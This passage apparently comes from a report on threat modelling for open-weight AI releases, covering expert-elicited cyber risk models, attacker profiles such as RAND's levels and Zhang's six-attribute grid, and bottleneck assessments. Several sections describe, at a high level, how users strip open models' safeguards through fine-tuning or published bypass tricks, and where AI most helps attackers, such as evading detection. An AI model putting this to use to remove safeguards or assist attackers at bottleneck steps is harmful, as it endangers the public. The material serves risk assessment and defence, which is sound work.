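The starting values describe attackers who get no useful help from AI. Murray and colleagues took them from incident data, case studies and reports by police and security companies, and a cybersecurity expert reviewed each model. This data is incomplete because attackers rarely publicise their failures and victims often don't disclose attacks.

The estimates of AI's effect use two sets of test problems. Cybench has 40 tasks in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities. The experts judged how much each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve a task of a given difficulty. No experiment has measured that relationship, so the numbers are informed opinion.

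Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They assessed a single scenario, in which a criminal group attacks small companies with ransomware. The scenario had ten factors to estimate at each of five levels of AI ability, so a full set contained 50 estimates. Each estimate included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a degree of confidence. The experts then discussed their answers online and gave a second set.

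Repeating this for every scenario would have taken too long, so for the other eight the team prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to give estimates as five different cybersecurity specialists. One human expert checked the results for implausible values. A computer then drew values from the estimated ranges many times and calculated the expected damage each time, which gave a spread of results for each scenario instead of a single figure.

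#### Results and uncertainty

With the best AI of October 2025, expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios, and it rose most in amateur phishing. It rose further when the team assumed a model that could solve all the tasks. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, and no single factor explained the increases across the scenarios.

In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, expected damage fell. The simulated experts argued that the AI tools of the time would hinder skilled attackers. Part of the fall was an artefact, because the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the starting estimates, which cut off rare but very costly outcomes and lowered the average.

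People also assessed the ransomware scenario, so their estimates can be used to check those of the simulated experts. On the probabilities of completing each step, the two groups differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. On quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower. The people's estimates of the increase in total damage were much larger than the simulated ones, in places more than ten times as large. If the same pattern holds for the other eight scenarios, their results are too low.

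The human estimates also have problems. One expert apparently overlooked the starting figure and gave a value a third of its size, and another gave the same answer at every level of AI ability. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that experts can see where they disagree, and they consider comparisons between scenarios more useful than the totals.

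These risk models fit open weights well in one respect, because they assume attackers have full use of an AI model's dangerous abilities. Murray and colleagues omit the chance that safeguards will stop an attacker, a factor that would matter more for a well-guarded closed service. But their risk models compare the risk with AI to the risk without useful AI. To estimate marginal risk, a developer would have to run the calculation for the new AI model and for the best one already available, then take the difference. That difference would often be small compared with the uncertainty in each result.

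The method does not cover every kind of attack. Neither set of test problems involves deceiving people, so the experts had to extrapolate from technical tasks. If no one yet carries out an attack, the number of attackers starts at zero, and a percentage increase cannot be calculated. Biological attacks are even harder to quantify. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out that cybersecurity experts can check their judgement against decades of incidents, but biosecurity experts have no comparable database and have to reason about attacks that have never occurred.

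*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to decide when a model's cyber risk becomes intolerable. In these diagrams, which Murray and colleagues also use, the probability of each factor depends on the factors that lead into it. Jackson and colleagues see two advantages: the networks make these dependencies explicit, and analysts can update the networks as test results and incidents come in. Getting reliable numbers from experts remains difficult.

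### Attackers who adapt

Security analysts argued about such numbers long before anyone applied them to AI. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used an event tree to rank 28 biological agents by the risk that terrorists would use them. *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of a 2008 review by the US National Research Council, describes a tree with 17 stages, including the attackers' choice of target and the authorities' chances of stopping them, and up to 350 million paths for each agent. Experts supplied the probabilities for every stage, so the model treated a terrorist's choice between targets like a chance event.

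The review committee objected to this treatment. In a January 2008 draft, quoted in the department's reply, it argued that the probability of an attacker's choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input". Guarding one target may send an attacker to another, whereas repairing one valve in a reactor does not make another more likely to fail. A model with fixed probabilities would count an attack as prevented when it had only moved to another target. The committee wanted DHS to model terrorists as people who watch the defences and choose whatever best serves their aims.

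The draft recommended against basing decisions on the 2006 assessment until DHS had corrected it. The official summary of the final report, the National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), repeats the doubts about how DHS modeled terrorists' behaviour. It also lists mathematical mistakes and models far more detailed than the available data could support.

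#### The department's reply

DHS (2008) answered that its probabilities already accounted for intelligent attackers, because the intelligence analysts who supplied them had discussed what terrorists want and how they decide. According to DHS, committee member Stephen Pollock had agreed at a 2007 meeting that an analyst could account for an attacker's reasoning in this way.

DHS also criticised the committee's alternative, a model in which terrorists choose whatever causes the most damage. To do so, they would have to know the consequences of each choice in advance, which even the US government could not always predict despite years of specialised modeling. A realistic version would have to use the consequences terrorists expect, and the department said no data on those expectations existed.

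DHS added that specialists disagreed about whether to assign probabilities to terrorists' decisions. It had asked two risk analysts, Detlof von Winterfeldt and Barry Ezell, to review the literature and poll leading experts, and it concluded from their work that the practice was at best reasonable and at worst open to scientific debate. A simpler analysis DHS had run alongside the event tree also confirmed 75% to 80% of the rankings. But DHS had commissioned the poll it used to defend its own work, and two methods can agree because they share the same assumptions. In its public *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report*, DHS promised to adopt the recommendations it found credible and substantiated.

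DHS's first reply works only while the defences stay the same. An analyst can estimate how likely terrorists are to choose a target today, taking their intelligence into account. But an official choosing between defences needs to know what terrorists would do after the government protected that target, and the estimate doesn't cover that. The department's criticism of the alternative is stronger, because attackers make mistakes and often don't know which method would work best.

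Schneier's cost rule makes the attacker's choice an output of the analysis, as the committee wanted. When bribery becomes too expensive, the predicted method changes from bribery to threats without any new estimate. But the rule assumes that the burglar knows the price of every method, which is the weakness DHS identified. An analyst can partly allow for this by asking which branches a particular kind of attacker is likely to know about and be able to afford.

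#### Adaptation in models of AI misuse

The models by Murray and colleagues allow for some adaptation, because the number of attackers and of attempts can grow as AI improves. To look for signs that AI would lead attackers to pursue larger victims, they also compared pairs of scenarios that differ only in the size of the target. They found no clear sign of this for ransomware. For attacks on infrastructure, the number of attackers aiming at large facilities grew more than the number aiming at small ones, but successful attacks on large facilities grew less than those on small ones.

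Murray and colleagues left new defences out of these models because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders, so the results describe what would happen if defenders did not respond. Criminals also change their methods for reasons unrelated to AI. The ransomware group Cl0p, for example, used to both lock and steal its victims' files but increasingly only steals them. Murray and colleagues expect to revise or replace their models as such methods change.

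An estimate of this kind is valid only for the defences and criminal methods that exist when it is made, but an openly released model stays in circulation after both have changed.

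## Describing the attacker: capability, resources and intent

In Schneier's example, the cheapest way into the safe without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe, but a burglar needs to have $20,000 to use it. The values in an attack tree or a chain of steps depend on who is attacking, so the analyst also has to describe the attacker. Such descriptions usually cover what attackers can do and what they want to do.

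### Capability times intent

Defence analysts often define a threat as capability multiplied by intent. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces the formula to a 1958 article on disarmament by J. David Singer, an American political scientist. Singer's version was

threat perception = estimated capability × estimated intent.

Later users dropped "perception" and "estimated". Both words matter because Singer was describing how much danger one government sees in another, and a government can misjudge a rival's weapons as well as its plans.

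Because the formula multiplies capability by intent, the threat is zero if either of them is zero. A hostile country with no weapons poses no threat, and neither does a heavily armed country with no wish to attack. If the formula added the two factors, a well-armed ally would look dangerous. Governments can remove a threat by eliminating either factor. Singer's article proposed reducing capability by transferring weapons to the United Nations. Greenhough points out that the Cold War threat ended because intent changed when the Soviet Union fell.

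Multiplying capability by intent also means that extra capability adds the most threat when it goes to people who already want to cause harm. Suppose an analyst scores capability and intent from 0 to 1, and a new tool adds 0.2 to everyone's capability. The threat from a person with an intent of 0.9 rises by 0.18, which is 90 times the rise of 0.002 for a person with an intent of 0.01. Nobody can measure intent on such a scale, so the formula is more useful for organising an argument than for calculating a result.

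### What a release changes

"Capability" can refer to the attacker or to the AI model. Actor capability is the skills, knowledge, money, equipment, organisation and time an attacker has without the model. Model capability is what the model can do, including after someone has modified it or given it tools. Publishing the weights makes the model's capability available to attackers, which helps some of them more than others.

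What attackers already know also affects how they would use a model. Zhang distinguishes between using it to fill gaps in knowledge, using it to speed up familiar work, and working with it on difficult problems. A model might be good at one of these and poor at another, so a single score for its ability in biology or hacking does not show whom it would help. Zhang cites analysts from the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, who likewise argue that misuse risk depends on how a model's abilities combine with the attacker's skills and equipment and the rules in force around them.

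### Two earlier scales

#### RAND's five levels

A widely used scale sorts attacks into five levels of "operational capacity". It comes from RAND's (2024) study of how AI companies could protect model weights from theft. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same levels for the theft of research ideas. The table gives the upper limit of each level.

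| Level | People | Time | Budget | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| 2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies |
| 4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
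| 5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Top priorities of the most capable states |

The levels describe operations, so the same group can appear at more than one level. A capable hacking group counts as level 2 when it attacks indiscriminately and may count as level 3 when it concentrates on one company. Each level includes all the capabilities of the levels below it.

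A company can use this ordering to choose its defences. RAND asked experts how feasible 38 methods of attack would be at each level. The experts judged eight of these methods infeasible for the first three levels but feasible for one or both of the top two. A company that expects only criminals can do without defences against those eight.

RAND acknowledges that putting money, skill, staff and access on one scale is a simplification. The problem is clearest at level 3, which includes both criminal syndicates and insiders, such as a disgruntled senior researcher. An insider has far less money and help than a syndicate but already has access to sensitive systems. RAND groups them together because defending against either takes a similar investment. This makes sense for a company planning its security, but it is little help in judging what each kind of attacker could do with a model.

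Closed developers rely on their weights being hard to steal, and publishing the weights removes that protection. In a 2025 policy that Zhang quotes, Google DeepMind expects that the people who would gain most from a model's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons have low to medium resources and are unlikely to be able to steal weights secured at RAND's third level. The same people could download the weights of an open model.

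#### The STIX vocabulary

Security companies and governments exchange information about attackers using a different scheme, a standard format called STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression). In version 2.1 (OASIS, 2021), analysts describe an attacker by choosing from fixed lists of terms. The lists include twelve types of attacker, such as criminal or terrorist, and seven roles, such as sponsor or malware author. Another list has seven levels of sophistication, from "none" for a complete novice to "strategic" for an attacker who can plant flaws in companies' supply chains.

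STIX records skill and resources separately. The version 2.0 text, *6.11 Threat Actor Sophistication*, explains that a brilliant attacker may have little money, while an unskilled one may have the backing of an organised crime ring. Neither fits naturally on RAND's scale. STIX also has fields for an attacker's goals and main motivation, as Anomali's *Supported Attributes for STIX Entities* shows, so it covers both parts of Singer's formula.

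Analysts use STIX mainly to label attackers they are already tracking. Zhang notes that its terms were not designed as a graded scale for deciding how to test a model. A developer needs such a scale to describe people who may not have attacked anyone yet.

### What twelve developers write about attackers

Zhang collected every description of an attacker from the parts of twelve AI developers' published safety policies that cover CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, as the policies stood in April 2026.

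A few of the descriptions are precise. The startup Magic describes an attacker with the skill of a talented computer science undergraduate, who spends three months and $1 million on computing. That is enough detail for a tester to recruit suitable participants and set a budget. Meta refers to "low and moderate skill actors" and OpenAI to "professional hackers", which leaves most of those choices to the tester. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker in either field.

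The same label can also mean different things at different companies. Anthropic gives an undergraduate science or engineering degree as an example of a "basic" technical background, while Microsoft gives an education in those subjects as an example of medium skill. If both companies tested their models with science graduates, Anthropic would be studying its least skilled attackers and Microsoft its middle group, and readers comparing the results might not notice the difference.

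Vague labels for attackers can make a conclusion hard to interpret. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Readers need to know what "moderately-resourced" means to tell which countries this covers and whether a wealthy private group could do the same.

Several of the companies promise realistic tests. Zhang objects that a test can only be realistic for a particular attacker. Testers may, for example, give a model five attempts at a task or a hundred, and count it as successful if any attempt works. The realistic number depends on the attacker's time and money. The UK's AISI has found that models succeed more often at cyber tasks when testers spend more to let them process more text. A cheap test may therefore understate what a well-funded attacker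 could achieve.

The survey covers mainly developers of closed models. DeepSeek and MiniMax, two major publishers of open weights, have published little about the attackers they consider, although they have the fewest ways to correct a mistake after release. The survey covers only published policies, so they may have done this work privately.

### Six attributes and 29 tiers

As a remedy, Zhang proposes a grid of six attributes for describing any attacker in either field. He drew the attributes from earlier work on terrorism, biological weapons and cybersecurity, including RAND's scale.

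| Attribute | What it covers | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Skill in using, running and modifying AI models | Writes prompts in an existing interface | Makes breakthroughs that redefine what is possible |
| Prior domain knowledge | Expertise in the relevant field without AI's help | No relevant knowledge | Intuitive mastery |
| Organisational capacity | Structure of the group | A few people at most, who share all the work | An institution of 100 or more people |
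| Operational infrastructure | Equipment and facilities already available | Only what the public can get | Large facilities the attacker can keep running |
| Financial capacity | Money for acquiring more | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon | Length of the effort, including preparation | Under 24 hours | Over six months |

Infrastructure has four tiers and each of the five other attributes has five, for a total of 29 tiers. A full profile chooses one tier for each attribute, so there are 12,500 possible profiles. No developer could test a model against all of them. Zhang lets analysts specify a range of tiers when they are uncertain or are describing a varied group, but analysts still have to decide which profiles matter.

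The attributes separate infrastructure, which attackers can use now, from financial capacity, which determines what they could buy. Zhang also distinguishes between using equipment and controlling it, because a researcher can be locked out of a university's laboratory but not out of a private one they own. The knowledge tiers also cover tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that written instructions do not fully convey.

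To categorise organisations, Zhang adapted a study of 254 cases from a database of terrorist attacks. The categories depend on whether a group has leaders, specialised roles and a central command. A group with specialised roles can pursue several lines of work at once and recover when one fails, which even the most skilled lone attacker cannot do.

#### Putting numbers on money and time

Zhang based the tiers for money and time on records of real attacks. One source, a study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, found that nearly all cost less than $50,000 in 2026 dollars, which is the upper limit of his second tier. The 2010 stabbing of a British member of parliament cost at most about $75. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $900,000, which falls in the middle tier. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its programme to make the nerve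 agent sarin, well into the highest tier. Zhang then checked the boundaries against current prices for computing, laboratories and hacking tools.

He calls the top tier preliminary because expensive attacks are rare and their financing is hard to reconstruct. At every tier, the records show only what attackers spent, which may be much less than their financial capacity, the amount they could have spent. Spending is an especially poor guide to governments' capacity. RAND explains that a state with existing tools and staff can carry out one more cyberattack for far less than it would cost to build that capacity from nothing.

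The time tiers combine records of terrorism cases and cyberattacks. An American database of terrorism cases from 1980 to 2016 had usable dates for 272 of its 1,360 cases. In about 5% of those 272, the attackers planned for less than a day, and in a quarter they planned for more than nine months. For cyberattacks, Zhang used figures from the security company Mandiant on how long intruders were inside a network before they were detected. The median in 2025 was 14 days, and about 12% of intruders went undetected for more than six months.

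These figures measure different periods, as Zhang acknowledges. The terrorism data cover preparation before an attack, while Mandiant measures from the time the attacker breaks in. How long an intruder stays hidden also depends on the victim's defences, so a short stay doesn't necessarily mean the attacker was impatient. The data show that attackers' timescales range from hours to years, but they provide little support for the exact boundaries between tiers. Zhang also included two tiers shorter than a week because AI may let attackers work faster than these records suggest.

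### Two profiles and the tests they need

Zhang fills in the grid for two imaginary attackers. One is a lone extremist with graduate training in biology, access to a university laboratory and months of planning, but little money. The other is a group of five criminals who know more about AI and have more money, but know less about their targets and want a quick return.

RAND's scale would fit the lone researcher poorly, because a budget under $1,000 corresponds to its lowest level while several months of effort corresponds to its third. Zhang's grid treats budget and time separately, and both affect how a developer should test the model.

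The researcher already has much of the relevant knowledge, so testers would learn little about how much the model helps from a quiz on biological facts. Zhang suggests recruiting participants with doctoral or postdoctoral training and testing whether the model can help them with planning and logistics. For the criminals, he suggests testing whether the model supplies the knowledge they lack. He would run this test over several sessions because the group can divide the work and return to it. If a policy called both attackers "moderately capable", testers would have no reason to treat them differently.

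The choice of attacker profile affects which experimental results are relevant. In a March 2026 trial by Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, novices answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately with several leading models as with internet search alone. That result applies to a novice profile, but a developer could not use it to estimate how much the same models would help Zhang's researcher.

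The two profiles also show that the tiers are hard to apply consistently. Zhang places the researcher's AI skill in the tier for people who can set up and run their own copy of a model, but describes the researcher as having minimal experience beyond consumer interfaces. He codes the criminals' infrastructure as equipment they own and control, but describes it as rented. The ability to run a private copy matters for an open-weight release because someone without it depends on a hosting company that might notice misuse. Zhang assessed the grid himself against a published list of criteria for taxonomies. A better test would be to give several analysts the same description and see whether they choose the same tiers.

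Even an imperfect profile is useful if the developer writes it before testing. Otherwise, a developer whose model helped experts but not novices could decide afterwards that novices were its main concern. Medical researchers publish analysis plans in advance so that they cannot pick whichever analysis gives the result they want. Zhang proposes the same practice for developers, along with outside audits and a public register of profiles and results.

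### When one release reaches everyone

A closed developer can offer its strongest model to approved customers and a more restricted one to the public. The publisher of an open model has no such choice. Tse and colleagues describe four types of people who could misuse it:

- Ordinary users do not change the weights. They rely on existing software and on published tricks for getting round safeguards.
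- Skilled developers can fine-tune or edit a model with public tools and a single powerful computer.
- Professional teams can retrain a model fully and build complex systems around it.
- Well-resourced actors have expertise, data, money and computing power comparable to those of the company that made the model.

These types correspond mainly to Zhang's attribute of technical sophistication and partly to resources. They leave out what a person knows about biology or about other people's networks, so an experienced virologist who has only used a chatbot would count as an ordinary user. A developer would also need Zhang's other attributes to distinguish that virologist from a teenager with the same computer skills.

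Tse and colleagues argue that the connections between types of attacker matter more than any one type. Every type gets the model on the day of release. If a professional team removes the model's safeguards once and publishes the modified version, ordinary users can run it without knowing how the team made it.

They conclude that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. They also recommend judging an open model by the most that a well-resourced actor could get out of it, much as OpenAI did when it fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm before release. They think developers might be able to raise the threshold over time if the open community becomes good at finding and countering threats.

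#### The lone novice

Zhang's grid places the lone novice in the lowest tier of technical sophistication, and Zhang advises testers to match their effort at bypassing safeguards to that tier. This is reasonable for a closed service, where a novice has to get past the safeguards with simple prompts. But it could be badly misleading for an open model, because the novice may be using a version that experts have already modified. Testers should therefore give novice participants that version instead of the original.

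Experts can pass on only some of their advantages to novices. A novice may be able to download a model with its safeguards removed, extra training and software that lets it carry out long tasks. The download does not provide a laboratory, money or months of free time, nor can it replace all the practical skill that comes from experience. The threat model for an open release should therefore assume an attacker with an expert's control over the model but otherwise a novice's skills and resources.

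How often novices would get a version without safeguards depends on the model. Casper and colleagues found that such versions are common, but the largest models are too big to run on ordinary computers. Novices would have to rent access to a modified version of these models, and hosting companies could refuse to offer it.

Sharing can also work in the opposite direction. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a thief who cannot use a stolen AI technique may sell it to someone with more computing power and better engineers. Both cases complicate the use of Singer's formula. When applied to one person at a time, the formula gives a threat of zero for a hobbyist who strips a model's safeguards out of curiosity, with no wish to hurt anyone, even though the hobbyist's work may make a malicious stranger more capable.

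### Should a profile include intent?

Zhang's grid covers capability but leaves out intent, the other half of Singer's formula, because he set out to classify only the capacities that would help someone cause harm with AI. His written profiles mention ideology and financial gain, but none of the 29 tiers includes them. Motive does affect the tiers indirectly, though. He gives the criminals a short time horizon because they want to be paid soon.

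#### The case for leaving it out

One reason to leave intent out is that it is hard to observe. An analyst can often find out whether someone has access to a laboratory, but has to infer what that person plans to do there. Even DHS, which defended assigning probabilities to terrorists' choices, said no data existed on what terrorists expect their attacks to achieve.

Intent can also change faster than capability. In Greenhough's example, the Soviet collapse removed a hostile government while its weapons still existed. Conversely, hostile intent could emerge after a model's release. The weights remain in circulation for years, and in that time a new extremist movement may form or a peaceful government may become hostile. A developer that published the model because nobody seemed to want to misuse it could not withdraw it.

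Testers can do much of their work without knowing about intent. They can recruit trained biologists who have no wish to harm anyone, and estimate how much a model would help someone with the same training who tried to cause harm. Meta makes this assumption of intent explicit in its policy, where it promises to model "competent, incentivized adversaries". In Singer's terms, the testers assume maximum intent and measure only capability.

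#### The case for including it

A release decision also depends on how many people would attempt an attack. RAND notes that its feasibility scores apply to a single operation, and that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 63%. A profile of the attacker's capabilities would be the same whether there was one attempt or 100. For this reason, Murray and colleagues included the number of attackers and the attempts per attacker in their formula for expected damage.

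A profile that covers only capability and resources also describes many harmless people. Thousands of scientists have graduate training in biology and access to a university laboratory, and almost none of them are dangerous. A developer would greatly overestimate the danger by counting them all as potential attackers, but it might overlook the few who intend harm if it dismissed the whole group.

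Motive also affects the choice of target and method. A criminal group that wants a ransom needs a victim who can pay, while an extremist may care more about publicity. Zhang criticises labels such as "terrorists" because they don't indicate skill or money. But they do give some indication of motive, which his tiers leave out, and that is an argument for using them.

#### Using both

How much a threat model should rely on estimates of intent depends on the kind of misuse. For fraud and ransomware, police and security companies have records from which to estimate how many people already try, and motive is rarely in doubt. A developer that leaves intent out of the analysis ignores this useful evidence. Attacks with biological weapons are so rare that any estimate of the number of attackers would be mostly guesswork. For these attacks, testing whether the model would help a capable person who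 tried is more informative, as long as nobody treats the result as the probability of an attack.

Zhang's money data also provide some information about intent, because every case involves someone who tried to cause harm. They suggest that most people who planned terrorist attacks in Western Europe had little to spend, and that well-funded groups like Aum Shinrikyo are rare. A developer could use this to decide which attacker profiles to test first. But the data cover only plots that became known, and they date from before attackers had capable AI models.

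Releasing a model could increase the number of people who attempt an attack. When the experts in RAND's study judged whether an attack was feasible, they considered whether an attacker would be willing to attempt it given the cost and risk. A model that makes an attack cheaper or easier could persuade people who had thought it too difficult, and running the model privately removes one way of getting caught. Capability and intent are therefore not fully independent, and a developer that assumes intent stays constant when estimating a release's effect may underestimate the increase in attempts.

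## Bottlenecks: the steps that hold attackers back

A bottleneck is a step that most would-be attackers fail at, so help with it changes the outcome more than help with other steps. A model that makes an attack look easier may persuade more people to try it, but how many succeed depends on how many get past the bottlenecks. Once analysts have described the attacker and broken the attack into steps, they can use the bottlenecks to decide which of a model's abilities to test.

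### The arithmetic of a hard step

Suppose an attack has four steps, which a typical attacker completes with probabilities of 90%, 80%, 50% and 5% (all invented). If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all four is

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.018, or 1.8%.

An attacker's overall chance of success grows by the same factor as the chance of completing the step that a model makes easier. If a model raises the chance of completing the easiest step from 90% to 99%, the overall chance rises only from 1.8% to 1.98%. Raising the hardest step from 5% to 50% increases the overall chance tenfold, to 18%.

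A step's starting probability also limits how much help with that step can achieve. Raising the 90% step to 100% would increase the attacker's overall chance of success by only a ninth, whereas raising the 5% step to 100% would multiply it by 20. Releasing a model that is mediocre at the hardest step could therefore add much more danger than releasing one that excels at an easy step.

An attack can have more than one bottleneck. If attackers completed the third step only 5% of the time instead of 50%, their overall chance of success would start at 0.18%. Relieving one bottleneck would raise it tenfold, to 1.8%, but more than 98% of attempts would still fail. The analyst needs to know the final probability and the number of attempts as well as the size of the increase.

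### Two assumptions behind the numbers

The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, but attackers may fail at several steps for the same reason. Suppose that five of 100 would-be attackers are trained specialists, and that an attack has two hard steps that only specialists can complete. If a model raised the success rate at the first step from 5% to 50%, the 45 extra people who got through would all fail at the second. The number of successful attackers would stay at five, although the calculation would give a tenfold increase.

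Shared causes can also make a model more dangerous than the calculation suggests. If both steps depend on the same skill, a model that supplies it makes both easier. *Tacit Knowledge*, a commentary on AI and biological risk, points out that the difficulties at different steps of such work interact.

The calculation also assumes that attackers have no other route. A step can be a bottleneck on one branch of an attack tree without holding attackers back, because they may be able to take another branch. If a different method works 15% of the time, attackers would already prefer it to the four-step attack, so raising the four-step attack's success rate from 1.8% to 18% would improve their chances only from 15% to 18%.

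### Bottlenecks, safeguards and difficult steps

A bottleneck is a point where attackers fail, whether or not anyone intended it. A safeguard is a measure meant to prevent misuse, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests or a supplier's check on its customers. A safeguard is a bottleneck only if it stops some attackers, and some of the most important bottlenecks, such as a lack of skill, are not safeguards. Because users can remove an open model's internal safeguards, a developer who argues that a release is safe has to point to bottlenecks outside the model.

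A step can be difficult without being a bottleneck. If it takes months of tedious work but nearly every serious attacker eventually finishes it, a model that helps with it saves time but leads to few additional successes. Whether a step is a bottleneck also depends on the attacker. A step that stops almost every novice may be routine for a specialist, so a list of bottlenecks is incomplete without an attacker profile.

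### Testing a model against a bottleneck

AI companies have built a type of safety test, called a bottleneck assessment, around this idea. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) defines it as a test of whether a model has specific capabilities that experts believe would remove bottlenecks to severe harm. The paper describes the practices of the Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

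Experts begin the assessment by using past cases to identify the technical, knowledge or operational barriers that hold attackers back. The developer then chooses tests that approximate the ability to overcome each barrier, and compares the model's results with those of human experts. Testers often use a version of the model that rarely refuses, because even attackers with few resources can get around refusals. The process takes a few days to a couple of weeks.

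A developer can argue that the risk is low if every route to a harm requires an ability that neither the attackers nor the model has, whatever else the model can do. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the developer has to show that key bottlenecks would remain even if the model were widely shared, as it would be after an open release. If the model overcomes every bottleneck the experts can identify, the developer adds safeguards as a precaution or moves on to a fuller simulation of the attack.

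#### How much help is too much

The hardest part is deciding what test score shows that a model has removed a bottleneck. One common approach compares novices who have access to the model with human experts. If the novices still perform well below expert level on the key tasks, the developer treats the bottleneck as intact. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that this approach assumes people well below expert level do not pose an unacceptable risk.

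That assumption can fail. Suppose, for example, that experts complete a step 60% of the time and novices 5%, and a model raises the novices to 30%. The novices still succeed half as often as the experts, but a novice's attack that depends on this step is now six times as likely to succeed. If potential attackers include many more novices than experts, the change could matter a great deal.

The result also depends on what the developer compares the model with. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), OpenAI's policy at the time was to compare a model's help with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic used the online resources of 2023, while Amazon and Meta used whatever was currently available. Suppose three successive models raise success at a bottleneck from 5% to 10%, then 20%, then 40%. Each model only doubles the chance of success compared with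 its predecessor, but together they increase it eightfold. A current baseline is right for estimating the marginal risk of a single release, but a fixed one is better for noticing that a series of acceptable releases has removed the bottleneck.

### Finding bottlenecks by cost

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind made the most detailed public attempt to locate bottlenecks in cyberattacks, in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They started from more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, across more than 20 countries. They used these and other incident records to choose seven common types of attack, including phishing, malware and denial of service, in which attackers flood a website with traffic until it stops working. They compare this set to the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation, because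 researchers can use it to track how AI changes the cost of the same attacks.

They first looked for bottlenecks in incident records from the security company Mandiant. To check the bottlenecks they found, they asked ten Google specialists in offensive security about 13 very damaging attacks since 2010, including the WannaCry ransomware outbreak of 2017 and the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020. Each specialist estimated, for two of the attacks, the days of work and direct expenses that a Google security expert of median skill would need for each stage of the kill chain without AI. The team converted the days into dollars using a salary of $500,000 and counted any stage that needed at least 10% of the total resources as a bottleneck.

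Weaponization, the stage at which attackers prepare their malicious software, was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 attacks and took 36% of the resources on average. Reconnaissance, or gathering information about the target, was a bottleneck in seven and took 19%. Exploitation, in which attackers use a flaw to break in, averaged about 10%. Some figures depend heavily on a single case. Leaving out SolarWinds lowers the average cost of the final stage, where attackers carry out their aims inside the network, from $525,000 to $16,500.

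#### What a cost share can show

A stage can take a large share of the money without stopping most attackers. In an attack with seven stages, at least one must take at least a seventh of the total, or about 14%, so every such attack has a bottleneck under the 10% rule. If weaponization took 36% of an attack's cost and a model made it free, the attack would still cost 64% as much as before. The attacker could afford about 1.6 times as many attacks for the same money, much less than the tenfold increase in the example with probabilities.

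The choice of cases also hides some bottlenecks. All 13 attacks were exceptionally serious, and Rodriguez and colleagues did not study comparable failed attempts, which would show where attackers give up. The estimates also assume skilled professionals, so a stage that takes them little effort could still be impossible for a beginner. This makes the estimates more useful for judging whether AI would let capable groups attack more often than for judging whether it would create new attackers.

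Rodriguez and colleagues then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished hacking challenges related to the bottlenecks, and it solved 11. That score is out of date, since models have become far better at finding and exploiting flaws. The results also supported a more lasting criticism, that testing at the time concentrated too much on exploiting vulnerabilities. Gemini succeeded in about 6% of exploitation attempts but 40% of attempts to avoid detection and identification, so a developer who tested only exploitation would have missed the area where the model was most helpful.

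This approach also helps defenders decide what to change. Evidence that a model makes reconnaissance much easier suggests where a bank should add protection, while a high score in a hacking competition does not. The developer of an open model could give defenders that evidence before publishing the weights.

### Meta's tests for cyberattacks and fraud

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the policy the company uses to assess its most capable models, contains two bottleneck tests. For cyberattacks, Meta first gives a model simple hacking challenges. A model that solves at least 75% of any category within ten attempts goes on to harder tests. These include automating at least one attack step that Meta's threat modeling has identified as a current bottleneck, and breaking into a defended network from start to finish. A model can therefore raise concern by performing one bottleneck step well,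 even if it cannot carry out a whole attack.

For fraud and scams, Meta works with internal and external experts to find the largest bottlenecks that AI could remove from criminals' operations. It then designs a test for each relevant ability and sets a score at which the model counts as high risk. One example is moving stolen money through chains of accounts, where manual work limits how much scam centres can process.

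In the cyberattack test, a bottleneck is a step in a single operation. A scam centre already succeeds against many victims and wants to reach more, so its bottleneck is the slowest part of the process, as on a production line. If staff can write to 1,000 people a day but handle payments from only ten, a model that writes 10,000 messages adds nothing until the payments speed up. Analysts would therefore need to know how many victims a gang can handle as well as how convincing its messages are.

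Meta does not publish the full list of steps in its threat scenarios because it is still working out how to balance transparency against security. Secrecy is even more common in biology. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an earlier edition of the report by Bengio and colleagues, noted that key evidence about malicious actors and their technical bottlenecks remains confidential to prevent misuse. This precaution is reasonable, but it means outsiders can more easily check whether a model passed a bottleneck test than whether the developer chose the right bottleneck.

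### Information or hands-on skill?

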